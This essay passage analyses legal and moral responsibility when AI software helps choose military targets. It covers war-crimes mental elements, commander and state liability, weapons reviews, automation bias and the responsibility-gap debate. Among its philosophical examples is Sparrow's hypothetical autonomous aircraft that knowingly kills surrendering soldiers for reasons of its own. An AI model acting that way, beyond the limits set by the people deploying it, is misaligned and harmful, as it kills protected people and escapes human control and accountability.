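The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. Under the statute, people know that a consequence will follow if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

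Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. The article doesn't say the mistake must be reasonable. An officer who sincerely believes that a family home is a rocket store doesn't intend to attack civilians, however careless the belief. Unreasonableness is still relevant as evidence, because judges may doubt that a very foolish mistake was sincere.

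Recklessness, which lies between intent and carelessness, means knowing that you may cause harm and taking the risk anyway. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads Article 30 as excluding recklessness, and notes that in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the International Criminal Court declined to extend liability to foreseeable or accepted risks. Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the Yugoslav tribunal held in Galić's case that this includes recklessness but not mere negligence. A reckless attack on civilians could therefore be a war crime by the tribunal's test but not by the court's.

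The two treaties also differ on whether someone has to be hurt. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the Rome Statute punishes launching an unlawful attack, while the parallel crimes in Protocol I require death or serious injury. This difference matters for operators who supervise a weapon and fail to stop it. The Asser Institute's *New publication Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes research on such cases by the legal scholar Marta Bo. In one example, a weapon programmed to attack tanks targets a bus full of civilians instead. An operator who sees this and does nothing has arguably helped to cause the deaths but has not directed an attack at anyone. Criminal law more readily treats a failure to act as equivalent to an act when the crime consists of causing a result, so a prosecutor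 might have an easier case under the protocol's definition.

Reliance on software makes intent harder to find. According to Jain's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (2021), if a person relies on an algorithm to carry out an attack, there may be no one with the state of mind that the crime requires. Lowering the threshold to recklessness might not solve this. Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) finds that even forms of intent based on accepting a risk would often be insufficient when people and machines select targets together, because the machine changes what the people are aware of, and they can't knowingly accept a risk they don't notice.

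The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller objects that none of this is unique to machines. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) reports his view that a soldier who kills civilians by mistake has not committed a war crime either. Heller is right about a single mistake, but software can repeat one mistake across hundreds of targets, which gives commanders a chance to discover the pattern and correct it.

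### One strike, three operators

Suppose software identifies a house as a rocket store and recommends a strike. An operator approves it, and the strike kills a family of six. The operator had ten minutes to decide, a recent drone video and a telephone line to the intelligence staff. The video showed men carrying long crates into the house. The crates contained water pipes, and the intelligence staff wrongly believed the family had left.

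- **The careful operator** watched the video, telephoned the intelligence staff and approved the target because both seemed to support the recommendation.
- **The trusting operator** approved it in 20 seconds without checking anything, and never considered that the software might be wrong.
- **The knowing operator** had read an audit which found that four in ten of the software's supposed rocket stores were nothing of the kind, but approved the target without checking anything.

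| Operator | Duty to verify | War crime if recklessness is enough | War crime under the Rome Statute | National military law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Probably met | No | No | Probably no offence |
| Trusting | Probably breached | Probably not | No | Possibly neglect of duty |
| Knowing | Breached | Possibly | Probably not | Neglect of duty, and possibly a more serious offence |

The careful operator made a reasonable mistake, which the law of armed conflict tolerates. The law would not tolerate it if a feasible check would have revealed the family, such as another ten minutes of surveillance on a target that was not about to leave.

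The trusting operator failed to do everything feasible, and the state the operator served could be responsible for that failure. A war-crimes prosecution would probably fail even under the tribunal's broader test, because the operator was unaware of the risk. National law can go further. American military law, for instance, punishes even negligent dereliction of duty. A charge of negligent killing would be harder to prove. The checks that the trusting operator skipped misled the careful operator, so a defence lawyer could argue that making them would not have saved the family.

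The knowing operator was aware of a 40 per cent chance that the house was not a rocket store. A court could call that reckless. It is much harder to say that an attack on civilians would follow "in the ordinary course of events", since the target was still more likely than not to be genuine. If the audit had found 95 per cent of the recommendations wrong, judges would probably not believe that the operator thought this one was right. The law does not specify the error rate at which judges should stop believing the operator.

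Although both operators made the same checks, the trusting operator is less exposed to prosecution because of a more complete automation bias. Their click logs would look identical, so a prosecutor would need other evidence, such as a record that the knowing operator had opened the audit.

### When fault moves to the commander or the state

A mistaken strike in 1999 shows how wrong information can relieve both aircrew and senior leaders of responsibility. During the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military procurement office. A committee advising the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor decided that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible because officials at another agency had given them wrong information.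 The Central Intelligence Agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and the United States paid compensation.

The same committee said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. Wolf quotes this to show that commanders are responsible for how their forces identify targets as well as for the targets they personally approve. A commander makes a decision about precautions when limiting officers to 20 seconds per target or buying a system that hides the age of its photographs.

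Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if three conditions hold. First, the commander knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes. Second, the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them punished. Third, the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. "Should have known" is a lower threshold than the one in Article 30, and it would cover some commanders who avoided finding out how little their officers checked.

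But command responsibility depends on a crime by someone else. If the trusting operator committed no war crime, the commander can't be responsible for one under Article 28, even if the over-reliance was foreseeable. The weapon can't count as the subordinate who committed the crime, since a machine has no intent. Courts also limit what they expect of commanders. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops he had sent to another country.

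A prosecutor could instead charge a commander directly, arguing that the commander knew more than the officers. Suppose an audit shows that one in ten approved targets is a civilian home, and the commander orders 50 more strikes on the same basis. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 targets are genuine is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. The commander can therefore be practically certain that some strikes will hit civilians, even though each officer can believe that their own target is probably lawful.

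That might meet the statute's definition of knowledge, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the commander directed an attack against civilians. Every large campaign includes mistakes, with or without software. If knowing that mistakes will happen were enough for guilt, nearly every wartime commander would be a criminal. The case against the commander would be stronger if they had rejected an easy and effective check, since that would suggest indifference to whether the targets were civilian.

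Foreseeability is becoming easier to prove. Researchers have published experiments on automation bias since the 1990s, the US Army has studied its own losses with the Patriot, and commanders can measure how many planted errors their officers catch. A commander who learns that officers catch only one in ten, and changes nothing, can't plausibly claim that the next failure was unforeseeable. Under national military law, this inaction could be neglect of duty even if the officers committed no crime.

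The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces without anyone having to prove a particular person's intent, and Article 91 of Protocol I requires it to pay compensation where the case demands. State responsibility best fits over-reliance that began with procurement. If a ministry bought software whose screen concealed its errors, gave officers no training and demanded hundreds of targets a day, the state is responsible for the failure to verify even if every individual followed instructions. This responsibility is hard to enforce because victims can seldom sue a foreign state over a military attack, and payments like the one for the embassy usually depend on negotiation.

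### Reviewing weapons before use

Article 36 of Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026). They distinguish this legal review from the Pentagon's policy review of autonomy in weapons and from technical testing, which establishes what a system can do.

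Article 36 refers to a weapon's "employment", and the ICRC says reviewers must consider its normal or expected use, although the article doesn't state that they must test the human and the machine together. If officers will normally have 20 seconds to approve each recommendation, testing the software alone doesn't cover its expected use. To assess a method of classifying targets, Wolf similarly combines the software's errors with the share that its operators catch. A reviewer could therefore reasonably approve software for a staff that catches most of its errors, but not for one that catches few.

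It is less certain that legal review covers advisory software. A program that ranks buildings applies no force, so it isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it could be part of a method of warfare if a military uses it to choose targets. Reviewers couldn't examine everything that informs an attack, however. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks to reviews of cyber weapons for criteria on which AI tools need scrutiny, since lawyers there have already had to separate weapons from ordinary code. A sensible limit would be to review only software that identifies particular people or objects for attack, or that estimates civilian harm. An error in either can lead directly to an unlawful strike if the officer doesn't notice it.

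Software also changes after the review. The ICRC says that states must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects, including when machine learning causes the change. Wood and Hamilton point out that armed forces have good reason to retrain a model on recent battlefield data, but that testing one version can take longer than building the next. Even small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens throughout development. This could catch problems while they are still cheap to fix. But the advisers would advise only at the company's discretion, so an independent reviewer would still have to approve the result.

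Some systems may be impossible to approve. The ICRC considers using an autonomous weapon equivalent to firing blind if the user can't understand, predict and explain its effects. It also thinks weapons that keep learning after activation would probably be indiscriminate by nature. A state could answer that thorough testing can make a weapon predictable even if nobody can explain each of its choices. An army that took that position would need to test the weapon in conditions close to those of the war it expected to fight.

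### The European Union's clause on automation bias

Civilian law has begun to address over-reliance directly. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias, the only cognitive bias named in the Act. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first time EU law has named a cognitive bias.

The Act requires the company that provides a system to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of the bias, which include organisational conditions that the provider doesn't control. For example, a hospital that gives its radiologists too little time can undo what the manufacturer did to counter the bias. An army could do the same with target-list software, so a military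 version of the clause would need to impose duties on commanders as well as suppliers.

The law would also need to require more than awareness of automation bias, since training about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's flight simulation. A rule that limited how many approvals an officer could give per hour, or required forces to measure how many errors their officers catch, would be easier to enforce.

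The Act excludes military systems based on their use, not their technology. A police force that buys high-risk image-recognition software must follow the rules on human oversight, but an army that uses the same software only to find targets does not.

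## Moral responsibility when a machine shapes the decision

A court may find nobody guilty after an officer and a program together pick the wrong target. Someone may still deserve blame, because people can act wrongly without committing a crime. Some philosophers think that certain automated weapons would cause harm for which no human can fairly bear even moral responsibility. They call this a responsibility gap. Others fear that institutions will instead blame whoever was sitting at the screen.

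### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has made no mistake. It knows that they are surrendering and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, but it is unclear who should face one here. The argument has five steps:

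1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. If an agent acts autonomously, from ends of its own, nobody else is responsible for what it does.
3. So neither the programmers nor the commander would be responsible for the acts of a sufficiently autonomous weapon.
4. The weapon would not be responsible either, because nobody could punish it.
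5. So nobody would be responsible, and using the weapon would be wrong.

Sparrow defends the first step mainly as a matter of respect. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. A practical reason is that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying who is responsible. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war, but objects to a weapon that would typically leave nobody responsible.

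For the third step, Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who do not answer for what their children do after the children leave home. The commander is a harder case, because we hold an officer responsible when artillery fire he ordered lands in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails for a weapon that really chooses its targets, because orders influence what the weapon does but do not determine it. The fourth step depends on the idea that punishment has to make someone suffer. A machine that could suffer in the right way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would still put a person in danger.

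The second step depends on autonomy in the philosophical sense. A Harpy selects which radars to attack, but its owners set its ends. Sparrow agrees that such weapons raise no new problem. He is concerned with machines that have something like beliefs and values and revise them for themselves. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that his argument applies to few machines, because the weapon must be sophisticated enough to choose its own ends but unable to feel pain or pleasure. An agent built on a language model may choose means its developers did not foresee, but that is not the same as having ends of its own.

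Sparrow also gives a version of the argument for machines that only advise. In his example, a fighter pilot sees icons that a computer has labelled friend or foe, and destroys an aircraft because its label is wrong. This version requires only that a person has to rely on a machine, even one that isn't autonomous, so it applies to the target lists that armies use now. But it supports a weaker conclusion, because even if the pilot is innocent, someone who tested or bought the display may be to blame.

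### Who could fill the gap

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller (2015) use this comparison against him in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Similarly, it is negligent to give a learner driver the keys and let them drive alone. By the same reasoning, commanders and politicians who send out a nearly autonomous weapon would be responsible for its unjust killings. This seriously weakens the third step, because losing control of an act doesn't excuse someone who chose to give up that control.

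Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that in almost every case some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, also rejects the responsibility gap. According to Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Robillard thinks an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or a socially constructed institution, with nothing in between.

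Responsibility differs from blame. Simpson and Müller explain the difference with a bridge built for vehicles of up to five tons. The driver is at fault if a seven-ton truck brings it down, and the engineer is at fault if it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough would have wasted money needed elsewhere. Engineers therefore work to a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system ought to have.

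Suppose a regulator allows an autonomous weapon one wrong attack in 1,000, and the weapon meets that standard. The people who deploy it are responsible for the one wrong attack, but they may not deserve blame for it. Simpson and Müller call this a "blameworthiness gap" and argue that the moral question is whether using the weapon distributes risk fairly. That question is difficult because the civilians who bear the risk have not agreed to it and may gain nothing from it. A single attack can't show whether a weapon meets the standard, so an army that doesn't count its weapon's errors can't use the standard to argue that it doesn't deserve blame.

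Designers can share the responsibility. Oimann notes that developers now settle some targeting questions that commanders used to, so the old division between maker and user no longer holds. In an article in Technology and Society, Cummings objects to the United States indemnifying weapons manufacturers against accidents on the battlefield. Cummings wants to end this for autonomous weapons and make the manufacturers and the armed forces certify that the weapons are safe.

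With so many people involved, it can be hard to know whom to blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Oimann argues that this differs from a responsibility gap, because the group as a whole may still be responsible. Responsibility is also not a fixed amount to be divided among the people involved. If three officers each skip a check that would have saved a family, each can be fully to blame. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further, arguing that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in AI. This is convincing when nobody tested the software, but less so when an unlikely error remains after careful testing.

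Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high rank accept responsibility in advance, signing a "blank check" for whatever the weapons did as a condition of holding a prestigious office. Blaming a person with no causal link to a killing would normally be scapegoating, but Champagne and Tonkens think informed consent makes it fair.

People sometimes accept responsibility without clear fault. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls authorising fire in Afghanistan in 2009 after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

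If a general accepted responsibility in advance for whatever an unpredictable weapon did, victims' relatives would have someone to hold responsible. The general may deserve blame for signing such an agreement, but signing it wouldn't make him or her guilty of a massacre. The general might also break the promise by accepting responsibility in public and then passing the blame down. According to a research summary from Adam Mickiewicz University, philosophers have paid too little attention to how real armed forces assign responsibility and to the incentives their commanders face.

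### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a person in an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The person then protects the technology, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But nothing in the control room directly showed the water level they needed to know, and the tank they inferred it from stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error, meaning the operators' errors and not those of the designers or managers.

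Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while the car was driving itself. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame because she had been looking down just before the crash, but her job was to watch a car that normally needed no help, and Mackworth's research had shown decades earlier how badly people do that kind of work.

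Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. Elish's cases show how blame can move to an operator but not how often it does. In at least one parallel military case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director in 2003, although the Army had trained its crews to trust the system.

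Approval screens could put targeting officers in the same position. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI recommendations they did not build or review and cannot fully audit.

### When it is fair to blame the operator

An operator needs knowledge, time and the power to refuse. Each can be missing even though the person looks fully in charge.

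**Knowledge** includes what is at the target and when the software tends to fail. Endsley and Kiris found that people lose awareness when they move from doing a task to watching it, so an officer's ignorance may come from the job rather than laziness. Even when the facts are on the display, the officer may not be fully to blame for missing them. French and Lindsay describe a small NASA experiment from 1992 in which an automatic checklist named the wrong engine for airline crews to shut down, while the ordinary instruments showed that the other was more badly damaged. Three-quarters of those crews shut down the engine it named, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist. The crews with the automatic checklist also discussed much less information before acting. When most trained people make the same mistake in the same cockpit, much of the blame belongs to the cockpit's design,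 although the mistake was avoidable, since some crews did check.

Time matters because pathologists in Rosbach's study made larger errors after wrong advice when they were hurried. An officer who has ninety seconds and cannot delay has a good excuse for missing something that takes five minutes to find, but an officer who approves a target in twenty seconds in order to leave early has no such excuse.

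**Power to refuse** requires more than a reject button. In the 2009 Air France crash, the aircraft's nose was at times so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The pilots had control of the aircraft, but its signals discouraged them from using it correctly. Lost skill has a similar effect, because an officer who can no longer read an aerial photograph without software has little basis for rejecting the software's findings. Pressure from superiors probably matters too, but the experiments on soldiers and cadets didn't test it.

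These conditions come in degrees, and so does blame. People can also be at fault for lacking them. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is to blame for drinking before driving. An officer who skipped the training on a system's known errors is similarly to blame for not knowing them, but an officer whose unit never offered the training is not.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, develop this idea about earlier choices into a theory of control. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's view that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. They extend this decision process to include machines, screens and other people, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

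The first is tracking, which requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also do so if circumstances change. If children were at the target, the system would register them and change its behaviour, and if there were none, it would not report any. A run of correct answers is not enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well until it was shown a husky in the snow, which it misclassified.

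The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

Suppose an officer's screen shows a building, a score of 92 per cent, a photograph, and buttons marked "approve" and "reject". To test tracking, take 100 buildings in which a clinic has opened since the software first listed them. Suppose the software detects 70 of the clinics and removes those buildings, leaving 30 for the officer to review. If the photographs are old and the officer spots only 3 clinics, the officer and software together respond to 73. With recent photographs and enough time, the officer might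 spot 18, raising the total to 88.

The system must also respond to reasons for attacking. An officer who rejected every proposed target would spare every clinic but ignore the case for destroying a real rocket store. The target list should also change if the commander decides to spare the city's waterworks.

Tracing requires looking beyond the officer:

| Person | Knows how often the software misses clinics | Accepts being accountable for the strikes |
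|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, from tests | No, expects the officer to catch the errors |
| Commander | No, has seen only an overall accuracy figure | Yes |
| Officer at the screen | No | Yes |

None of the three people involved meets both parts of the condition. If the developer gave the commander the test results and the commander understood them, the strikes would be traceable to the commander. But it would still be unfair to blame the officer for a clinic that the photograph didn't show.

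The theory improves on the phrase "in the loop" because a system can fail both tests with a person present at every strike, and could pass them without anyone approving individual shots. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the context determine how reliably a system must track reasons, and people may disagree about whose reasons are relevant. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon in their sense, and is to blame because of that control.

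### Losing moral skill

Operators who stop flying or reading images lose those skills. French and Lindsay argue that moral judgement can decline in the same way, which they and the philosopher Shannon Vallor call moral deskilling. Many armed forces teach ethics as a set of virtues, such as courage and integrity, that people acquire by practice. An officer who no longer has to decide whether an attack is right gets less practice, and may not be ready when the software fails or recommends something terrible.

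*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026) develops the argument from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff college, argue that deferring to a machine is also a habit, so it can weaken an officer's judgement even if the machine's advice reduces errors. They do not oppose AI, and they add that routinely ignoring a useful tool would be imprudent.

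This argument is plausible but has little direct evidence. Ringquist and Thompson do not measure anyone's judgement, and evidence about pilots' handling skills doesn't show that officers become worse at weighing civilian lives. The Israeli officers in *Black Box Warfare* were most wary of the software when they expected heavy civilian harm, so their moral caution had not disappeared. But a single experiment can't show what years of use would do. Practice without software can also teach the wrong habits, as when an officer who approves doubtful targets every day to please a commander learns to care less about doubt.

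A better test would be to assign some officers to use recommendation software for two years and others to work without it. Both groups would then judge the same cases without the software, including some with a good but easily missed reason to refuse.

### Would machines behave better?

People also make fatal mistakes without help from machines. In April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on the radar aircraft controlling the area had let the helicopters in, but the controller talking to the fighters didn't know. Cummings cites an investigation that counted 130 human errors. She argues that if a machine could be shown to choose targets better than people do, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

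Ronald Arkin's version of this case rests on the effects of emotion. According to French and Lindsay, he cites surveys in which soldiers admitted to unethical views about the laws of war, and argues that fear and rage overwhelm even trained people. A robot would not seek revenge for a dead friend or need to shoot first to save itself. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) makes a more modest claim, opposing a ban without concluding that using the weapons would be right all things considered.

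The best objection to comparing emotional soldiers with unemotional machines is that armed forces actually choose between different combinations of the two. Bo also disputes the contest between humans and machines in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. A vengeful commander can still choose where to send an unemotional robot and how much evidence it needs before it fires. Machines can also reproduce human prejudice. French and Lindsay describe a video-game experiment in which players under time pressure were more likely to mistake an unarmed man for an armed one if he was Black than if he was white. Software trained on decisions like theirs could repeat the error without feeling anything. Emotions can also prevent killing, since a soldier may hold fire out of pity.

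Cummings's claim still holds despite this reply if the comparison covers the whole arrangement, including the people who set it up. It then conflicts with Sparrow's first step. Suppose that in the same operations human crews would wrongly kill ten people and machines would wrongly kill four, but nobody would be responsible for the four. Rejecting the machines would mean six more deaths so that someone could be blamed. Respect for the victims seems a poor reason to do that, since most people at risk would presumably rather live. Sparrow's practical argument is better, because if nobody ever answers for the four deaths, commanders may grow careless and the number may rise to twelve.

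### Respect for the people killed

Some critics would reject even a machine that made no mistakes. Ramos writes that computers strip people of what makes them distinct, because they process arrays of pixels and don't see a child or a rifle. Sparrow objects in a later article, *Robots and Respect*, that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy combatants, or even express disrespect. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* describes a related objection from Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

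A response to Sparrow, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons do not differ from accepted weapons in this way. A gun crew that shells a trench at night doesn't know who is in it. If the shelling is compatible with respecting the enemy, sending an autonomous weapon to the same trench might be too, since in both cases a person has decided that the soldiers there are legitimate targets.

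Sparrow can answer by condemning some accepted weapons too. *Killer Robots* already criticises anti-personnel mines because nobody decides whom they kill, and most states have banned them. This answer is consistent, but it changes the objection to one against killing people without judging who they are, which humans can do without any machine. An officer who checked only that a listed target was male could tell the man's family who approved the strike, but could give them no reason for it except that the software had listed him.
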